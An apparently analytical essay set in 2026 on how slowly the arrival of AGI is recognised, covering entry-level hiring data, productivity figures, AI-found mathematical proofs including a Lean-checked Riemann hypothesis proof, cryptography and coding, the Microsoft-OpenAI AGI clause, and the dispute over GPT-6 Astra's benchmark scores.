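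Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. One objection is that interest rates better explain the fall in entry-level hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies that had hired freely when borrowing was cheap then cut back. A hiring freeze would hurt new graduates first, whatever its cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment in general, but that the evidence does not suggest they are a good explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

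The timing partly supports both sides. Employment in computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to language models, peaked in late 2022, according to Esposito and Zhang. That is too early for AI to have started the decline, because only 3.7 percent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services even in September 2023. But a shock from 2022 should have faded by now, and the gap for young workers was still widening in mid-2026 as AI spread. Most likely, something else started the decline and AI has since contributed to it, though nobody has yet measured the two effects separately.

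It is also hard to tell which jobs are exposed to AI. Researchers usually rely on scores that predict where AI could be used, but Bick and colleagues found that these scores explained only between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in actual use across occupations. Clerical workers, for example, used AI less than the scores predicted. Random errors in the scores would normally make a real gap between more and less exposed jobs look smaller. A false gap would appear only if jobs with high scores were also in trouble for some other reason, which is essentially what the critics suspect.

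A second dataset shows a similar pattern. Esposito and Zhang report that Revelio Labs, a company that collects online career profiles, put the gap at 20 percent for the youngest workers in August 2026. This makes an error in the ADP data less likely, but Revelio copied the original study's design, so its estimate is open to the same objection about interest rates.

The Danish and American findings may both be right. The Danish data end 18 months earlier, and Denmark's labour market differs from America's. The Danish study also compared adopters with non-adopters. If employers throughout an occupation had hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to do the work, both groups would have been affected and the comparison would have shown little difference.

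In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Two years earlier, 94.6 percent had reported no change. Tabarrok adds that the answers were similar for large and small firms. Among the firms using AI, 10 percent said it had taken over a task that an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it did something nobody had done before. These replies do not contradict the payroll data for young workers, because a manager who decides not to replace a junior employee who leaves may well answer "no change".

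### Why payrolls might not show an effect

Esposito and Zhang built a model of the economy to see how large a fall in employment they should expect at this stage. Firms in the model give a task to AI when computing and human checking together cost less than having a person do it. This cuts the hours needed for each unit of output. Paid hours recover as firms use their lower costs to sell more and as entrepreneurs launch new products that need staff.

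The recovery takes time because a firm that can suddenly answer customers' questions with fewer people does not immediately gain more customers. Paid hours equal hours per unit multiplied by units sold, so if AI cuts hours per unit by 4.75 percent, sales have to rise by about 5 percent to return paid hours to their previous level.

Esposito and Zhang then changed their model to make computing 50 percent more efficient and starting a new project 25 percent less effort. They ran it with the efficiency gain arriving either all at once or over about seven years, roughly the pace at which generative AI has spread.

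| How the efficiency gain arrives | How fast existing products can expand | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours back to normal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Instantly | 0.07% | about 4 years |
| At once | Gradually | 4.58% | about 3 years |
| Over seven years | Gradually | 0.23% | about 7 years |

The same technology causes a fall in paid hours twenty times deeper when it arrives at once than when it arrives gradually. With a gradual arrival, firms expand and new products appear while the savings are still building up, so the hours added nearly offset the hours lost. In all three cases, paid hours after 15 years are about 0.3 percent above their starting level.

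US payrolls contain roughly 160 million jobs. If hours translated directly into jobs, the sudden case would remove more than seven million of them, an obvious loss. The gradual case would remove about 370,000 over nearly four years, or around 8,000 a month. American employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, which was a slow quarter, according to Mutikani (2026) of Reuters. A loss of 8,000 a month would not be noticeable amid the usual monthly changes.

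The actual data look like the gradual case. Esposito and Zhang followed 72 industries from the end of 2022 to early 2026 and compared job losses at existing workplaces. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost, on average, an extra 1.1 percent of their 2019 employment. The standard error was 1.9 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be zero. They acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

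The model can therefore rule out some possibilities but not establish an effect. A sudden gain of that size is incompatible with the payroll figures. A gain that spread within two years is probably incompatible too. If existing products were slow to expand, it would have reduced hours by 1.1 to 1.9 percent, enough to appear as a stall in total payrolls. But Esposito and Zhang chose the 50 percent improvement as an experiment rather than estimating it from data. The long-run recovery also depends on how people respond to being richer. In the model, with a stronger preference for leisure, hours were still about half a percent below normal after 15 years, although living standards had risen.

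Payroll figures could also overstate the losses, because people who start businesses or work as contractors may not appear on any payroll for a year or more. Esposito and Zhang calculate that delays of one to three years would make a true fall of 0.23 percent look like 0.6 to 1.0 percent. Studies they cite find that firm formation has risen by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI is most useful for starting a business, but the new firms have not yet visibly affected payrolls in exposed industries.

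Under the model, any effect should appear among new recruits to exposed occupations, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their gap, before it reaches industry totals. An AGI that firms could put to work within a year would be much closer to the sudden case, and economists could probably see its effects without examining data on 22-year-olds separately.

### Productivity and the data centres

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* initially put productivity growth at 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at an annualised 3.6 percent for the quarter. On December 8, 2026, the Bureau revised these figures to 2.4 and 4.9 percent. The quarterly rate was the highest since 2020. Most of the revision came from output, which had grown faster than the first data suggested, while hours worked did not grow.

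The annualised rate of 4.9 percent means that productivity rose by about 1.2 percent in three months and would rise by 4.9 percent if that pace continued for a year. The yearly figure of 2.4 percent is a better guide. It equals the average since 2022 and is barely above the 2.2 percent average since 1947. During the computer boom, growth averaged 3.4 percent for seven years. Generative AI's effect lag therefore has no clear end date yet, more than seven years after GPT-2 and nearly four after ChatGPT.

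Some of the growth also comes from building AI rather than using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports the first official estimates for the third quarter, when business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent and software at 9.6 percent. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its chips are later put to good use. That source of growth would end if companies stopped building, but a law firm that had learned to draft contracts in half the time with AI would keep its gain.

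The investment figures overstate how much data centres add to American output because many of the chips are imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $60 million for imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. Rainey notes that imports of chips and other AI goods slowed growth in the third quarter, and that data centres also drew resources away from home building, which shrank.

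The available productivity figures are too coarse to show much about whether firms gain from using AI. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year, but manufacturers are not among the heaviest users of AI. Productivity rose by 5.0 percent at nonfinancial corporations, which include both the companies selling AI and many of their customers. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing labour, but high profits at companies selling chips and computing could also cause it.

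Companies have so far reported modest gains from AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, but only 37 percent credited it with any positive effect on operating profit. The 37 percent share has not risen since the previous year's survey. Respondents gave their own impressions, and even a tiny effect counted.

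Similarly, nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. That productivity gain is a little under half a percentage point a year. By the rough test used earlier, economists would need almost five years of unusually steady data to detect an increase of that size, or nearly thirty years of data with ordinary variation. Even if the executives are right, economists probably won't be able to confirm it from productivity figures alone before the three years are up.

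## Mathematics, cryptography and programming in 2026

In 2026, AI's effects in a few fields were visible without a statistical test. The clearest case is mathematics, where AI took sixteen months to go from winning school competitions to proving the most famous open conjecture.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as the moment when mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began experimenting with it. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so the results did not show that AI could do research.

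Harder tests followed a year later. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems on ten difficult problems and gave passing grades on seven of them, Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten major open problems. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding the solutions would have cost a paying customer roughly $2,000 in all.

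On October 6 OpenAI released 372 more results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI said that 63 percent of the results were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, provides the best measure of the change. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the new annual rate was sixteen times that record.

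Ranking problems by mentions makes it less likely that AI was only solving obscure questions that nobody had seriously tried. The evidence also weighs against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's October release.

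Earlier evidence was much less clear. A website that tracks the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine notes that people had solved some of them years earlier. Even in August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) called an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure.

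At most 68 of the 100 problems on this list remain, enough for about one more year at the same pace. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, warned in September that AI was using up the good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new problems, but he compared most of them to seawater around a country short of drinking water. If fewer problems are solved in 2028, the cause may be a shortage of good problems rather than weaker AI.

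Mathematicians recognised the change quickly. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments within three days of the October release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Specialists took about four months to recognise the change, counting from the June test. The true lag is longer by an unknown amount, because the companies had capable models in-house before they announced anything.

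### From proof to acceptance in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge instead published about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

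The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of established mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. *The statement is the right one.* Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts had examined.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran all of it on their own computers without errors.
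3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent programs confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's version and not an easier one that looked similar.
4. *Every step is valid.* Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published the same four questions eight days earlier, so mathematicians already had a standard to apply. They also didn't need to trust Anthropic, because Alpöge gave everyone the proof, while the Wright brothers had offered buyers conversations with witnesses. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his own checks on the University of Waterloo's servers and finished on November 21.

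A human proof that appeared on the same day shows how slow the older method is. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the posting, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

The one-day lag is measured from publication. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and Torres reports that he discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership, so the proof may have been finished some time before it was published. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

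Understanding the proof is taking longer. By November 22 Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with AI's help, but it relied on thirteen unproved statements. On November 25 a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided who should get its $1 million prize for a proof, because its rules predate AI, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

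Checking was fast partly because Mathlib already contained the statement, which is not the case for many other AI results. On October 10 only 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results had complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Even when a Lean proof is valid, the written proof published with it can be wrong if the two follow different arguments.

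AI companies usually leave others to verify and explain their mathematical results. *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an AI problem-solving contest at Caltech, objects that mathematicians must do this work without pay or credit. Computers have made it easy to check the logic, but experts still have to compare the statements and explain the ideas.

### New rules for conferences and hiring

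STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because people can now use AI to write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, each author may appear on at most five submissions, and all submissions are public and name their authors. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

Each STOC paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. The conference's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A correct proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, but the organisers now want separate evidence.

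STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without the new rules, and the public list of STOC papers shows 1,665. Submissions also rose by 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS, two other theoretical computer science conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. These figures only count submissions, and the extra papers may be worth much less than the old ones.

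Universities are reconsidering how they choose staff. In November 2026 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty had advised hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones. It also wanted them to test how well candidates understood the work. The limit on recent work suggests that these researchers no longer regard a long list of recent papers as good evidence of ability.

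Other groups are still deciding what to do. In October, 32 mathematicians held a two-day meeting at Harvard on research in the age of AI (Planet Musings, 2026). The organisers of FOCS, another theory conference, are asking researchers how to change its reviewing and format, with a deadline of January 4, 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*). STOC could act sooner because it needed only a vote of its 99-member programme committee and approval from its steering committee. A university would probably need years to change its degrees or promotion rules.

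### Cryptography: official statements within days

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret, also involved governments. Future quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so organisations have been moving to new systems that should resist them. In late 2026 AI produced new results about the mathematics behind some of those systems.

| Date | Public event |
|---|---|
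| November 2026 | A new Cryptography Incident Review Group discusses Anthropic's results at an invitation-only meeting at MIT |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes the results |
| By the end of November | The review group concludes that the results do not break the US standards and advises organisations to continue the switch |
| December 3 | NIST, the US standards agency, says it has assessed the results and remains confident in its standards |
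| Same week | US officials urge a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use |

The officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record, a security news site. AIAIAI.FYI lists a Washington Post report that technology companies were already speeding up their upgrades.

NIST took three days to respond in public, whereas the US government took fourteen months after the discovery of fission to provide its first $6,000 for research. The two delays are not directly comparable, because NIST only issued a statement, which costs almost nothing. A statement alone does not end the action lag. The companies' upgrades may end it, but nobody has published what they cost.

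The public dates also understate the delay. Experts had seen Anthropic's results before publication, and the AI companies had told the US government privately about the other discoveries. Officials could respond quickly because the replacement systems already existed, so they only had to tell people to switch sooner. If the results had broken the new standards, cryptographers would have needed to design and test replacements before anyone could switch.

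### Programming

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Infobae, a news site, reports that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly tell Claude what to write, then review the result.

The volume of code is a poor measure of useful work. The two Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis establish the same theorems, although one is more than 220 times as long as the other. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's wider role is lower. Using ratings from its own models, the company calculated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic builds the tool and employs some of its most expert users, so other firms are probably well behind.

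AI is also finding more mistakes in existing software. *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked at reports of security flaws in 2026. For cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used free programs, most of the additional reports credited AI. For Firefox and Microsoft products, AI received credit for only a small share of the increase. Databases of flaws that criminals had exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws, so discovery had sped up considerably while the harm that reached users had changed much less.

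Students may be reacting to all this. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard. It fell by 18 percent over two years, which implies a drop of about 7 percent in the first year. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students were choosing other subjects rather than avoiding university.

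Nobody has established why enrolment fell. Press reports blame AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, but the slump in computing jobs began too early for AI to have started it. Students may have been responding to a weak job market, whatever its cause. Graduate enrolment fell 27 percent over the same two years, and it depends partly on how many foreign students can get visas. If AI is responsible, students were reacting to what they expect it to do by the time they graduate, as well as to what it can do now.

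### Why these fields changed first

Mathematicians, cryptographers and programmers produce text or code, which an AI system can deliver in finished form. Using a proof doesn't require a new factory or a shipment of goods. There are also few legal steps, since theorems and most software don't need a regulator's approval. Cryptography is a partial exception because many organisations follow government standards.

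Checking the output also takes relatively little effort, though the three fields differ. A computer can check a complete formal proof with near certainty; the final comparison for the shorter Riemann proof took five hours. Programmers can test software automatically, but tests catch only the kinds of error that someone thought to look for. In cryptography, experts can confirm a weakness once someone has found it, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a system has none. They trust a system mainly because many capable people have failed to break it.

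The users in these fields are experts themselves, which may matter as much as how easily results can be checked. A mathematician can try an AI system and judge its answer without waiting for an employer to reorganize. A programmer who uses AI to write code already knows how to read code. By contrast, a patient can't easily tell whether an AI system's diagnosis is correct, and a hospital that wanted to rely on it would have to decide who was responsible for mistakes.

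### Effects on daily life

Daily life has already changed for mathematicians. Some have seen AI solve the problem they were working on, and young researchers face new rules on how committees will judge them. Hardly anyone else would have noticed. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice.

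Aaronson thought that critics who dwelt on this misunderstood how mathematics becomes useful. He had no doubt that if people came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers, some of them would find practical applications. That could take a long time, but he pointed out that AI might understand and apply the ideas instead, which would presumably be quicker. Either way, there has been little time so far for practical effects to appear.

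Most people may never notice the change in cryptography, because a successful switch to new encryption arrives as a routine software update and only a failure would be obvious.

Programming affects the wider economy most directly, but it is a small part of all work. If programmers do 2 percent of all work and AI halves the cost of that work, the rule for productivity gains given earlier implies that the whole economy would become about 1 percent more productive. If that gain arrived over three years, it would add a third of a percentage point to annual growth, and economists would need about nine years of unusually calm data to detect it. AI could therefore transform programming without clearly affecting the national figures, unless cheaper software also changed how people did other jobs.

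## Who decides that AGI has arrived: the Microsoft–OpenAI contract and GPT-6 Astra

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft included financial terms that depended on the arrival of AGI. The two companies changed the definition of AGI, then who would confirm its arrival, and in April 2026 they removed the link between AGI and money. When OpenAI's president said four months later that he thought AGI had arrived, no one was responsible for confirming it.

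### A contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

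| Terms | What would count as AGI | What anyone could observe |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (OpenAI's charter) | An announcement by OpenAI |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's accounts, in part |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that an independent expert panel verifies | The panel's verdict |
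| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its best technology to itself, and Microsoft would gain by disputing the declaration. The charter's definition would not have helped a court much, because it leaves open which work counts, how to measure performance, and whether a system that costs more than the worker it replaces would qualify.

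The profit threshold was more concrete. The news site The Information reported that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can measure profits, but profits depend on prices and customers as well as on ability. An AGI that OpenAI kept in-house or sold cheaply might never meet the threshold, while a popular product with narrow abilities could. Because a company would normally need many customers to earn $100 billion, waiting for those profits would have dated AGI years late. The wording also made the threshold harder to measure, because a system could qualify by being able to generate the profits before it had earned any.

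OpenAI (2025) announced the expert panel on October 28, 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but the panel would have to verify the declaration. This dealt with the conflict of interest, although OpenAI did not say in the announcement what evidence the panel would use. The new terms also made the verdict less important, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if they were AGI. A positive verdict would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have expired in 2030.

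The companies gave up this arrangement after six months. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. OpenAI said it wanted simplicity and greater predictability, which is believable because neither company could easily plan around payments that might stop as soon as a panel reached a decision. The companies never explained the earlier changes, and the profit threshold may have survived until the arrangement ended. In February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

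If the October 2025 terms had still applied that September, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have triggered a review by an outside panel, with large sums depending on its decision. The panel's confirmation would have provided the closest thing to an official date for the end of the lag between AGI's arrival and its recognition.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become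 a marketing term. Sam Altman had recently said much the same on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

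On September 6 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration that year.

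No public authority had to confirm or reject the claim that AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of new models is voluntary and does not amount to clearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also found no generally accepted test. Researchers have proposed many, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Several of these tests had not been tried on Astra, and the evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. Other tests need a robot, such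 as one in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### One model, two scores

The most discussed evidence for the claim was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. The nonprofit ARC Prize designed the games so that people can solve all of them, and tested them on about 500 members of the public. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

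ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the new model. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 99.9 percent in an adapted setup that also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long sessions so that it could reuse earlier work.

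In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every reasoning level, even with the extra reasoning switched off. Since Astra could clearly solve the games, its main difficulty in the standard setup was probably keeping track of what it had learned.

The standard setup allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. The adapted one is the better guide to economic effects because customers use a model together with its memory features, and this setup is closer to that. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels.

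ARC Prize did not accept either score as proof of AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that even a full score would not be enough, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most real situations do not. It does expect a future AGI to solve the games in the standard setup, so a low score there counts against a system. By that reasoning, Astra had not yet qualified.

OpenAI published results for Astra on launch day and revised five of them soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

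### What the experts said

Some experts thought Brockman was years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed, because the language models of the time could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's view that people confuse how general a system is with how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good at anything. Todd makes the same distinction in *Do we already have AGI?* and suggests that even GPT-2, from 2019, may have been general but weak.

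Two researchers who had worked on AGI long before it was fashionable disagreed. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thought a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does, whereas today's models train on most of the internet and use a lot of computing power to answer even simple questions.

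These objections have little to do with the economy. If AGI means a system that can do most economically valuable work, a machine that does what Goertzel can do, but faster, comes close to qualifying. Bach's point affects how much a system costs to train and run, but an employer who can afford it has no reason to care how much text it was trained on.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, responded on launch day with *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the system impressive and probably a real advance. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not. When Huang made his announcement, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific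 question "by corporate fiat".

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the advisory firm Forrester, quotes that reply, but Forrester sided with Huang on the main point. Its criteria, published in August 2025, required a system to teach itself, build tools and collaborate, and it judged that Astra met them at the lowest of four levels. Astra had written its own software libraries to solve unfamiliar games, but what it learned disappeared at the end of each session, and it was weak at collaboration. Forrester accused critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. But its own standard was low, since a system at the first level only has to work well in one specific domain under close supervision, which most people would not call general.

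Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be very surprised if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He suspected that no single test could show that an AI is "general". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definition, arguing that what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the technology.

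The starting date for all four lags depends on who is right. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, the first AGI is at least three years old and most experts have still not recognised it. If Brockman is right, the lags began sometime in 2026, and if Marcus is right, they have not begun.

### Tests written in advance

One way to keep people from changing the test for AGI is to write it down before any AI can pass it. Marcus did this at the end of 2024 in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They named ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. As of Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them.

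Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predict when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" a general AI system. In October 2026, a month after Brockman's claim at a press briefing, the median forecast was November 2030. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has to meet an easier standard, was September 2027. Nearly two thousand people had answered each question, and they evidently did not think the claim had settled whether AGI had arrived.

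*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, provides the most detailed test. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. The test adapts the methods psychologists use to measure human intelligence and gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both did well on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories.

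That score is an average of ten abilities, so it can hide a serious weakness. If a job needs all ten, the weakest one can matter more than the average. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90 percent, but a person who woke up each morning remembering nothing about their employer, colleagues or yesterday's work would struggle in most jobs.

Outside tools can sometimes make up for a model's weakness, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Brockman told Stratechery that letting a model write notes for itself had worked far better than OpenAI expected two years earlier. But notes that help in a game of a few hours may not replace years of experience in a job.

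Tests written in advance still give different answers when people apply them to the same system:

| Standard | When its authors set it | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Can do things nobody directly trained it to do (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | 2023 | Met, as earlier models had done |
| At least eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | 2024 | No known success at launch |
| Lowest of four levels of AGI (Forrester) | 2025 | Barely met |
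| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup (ARC Prize) | 2026 | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup (ARC Prize) | 2026 | 62.7% |

These tests use different definitions of AGI, but uneven ability would produce conflicting results even if they all used the same one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes current systems as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate ordinary computer programs. Most office workers could not attempt the mathematics problems, but they do something like the OSWorld tasks every day. Results vary even within computer security, where Willison reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, both tests of finding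 and exploiting security flaws.

These percentages cannot be compared directly, since one set of questions may be harder than another. But they show how an enthusiast and a sceptic can both cite accurate results for the same model.

### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted this kind of dispute nine years earlier in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). The essay starts from an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10 percent did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

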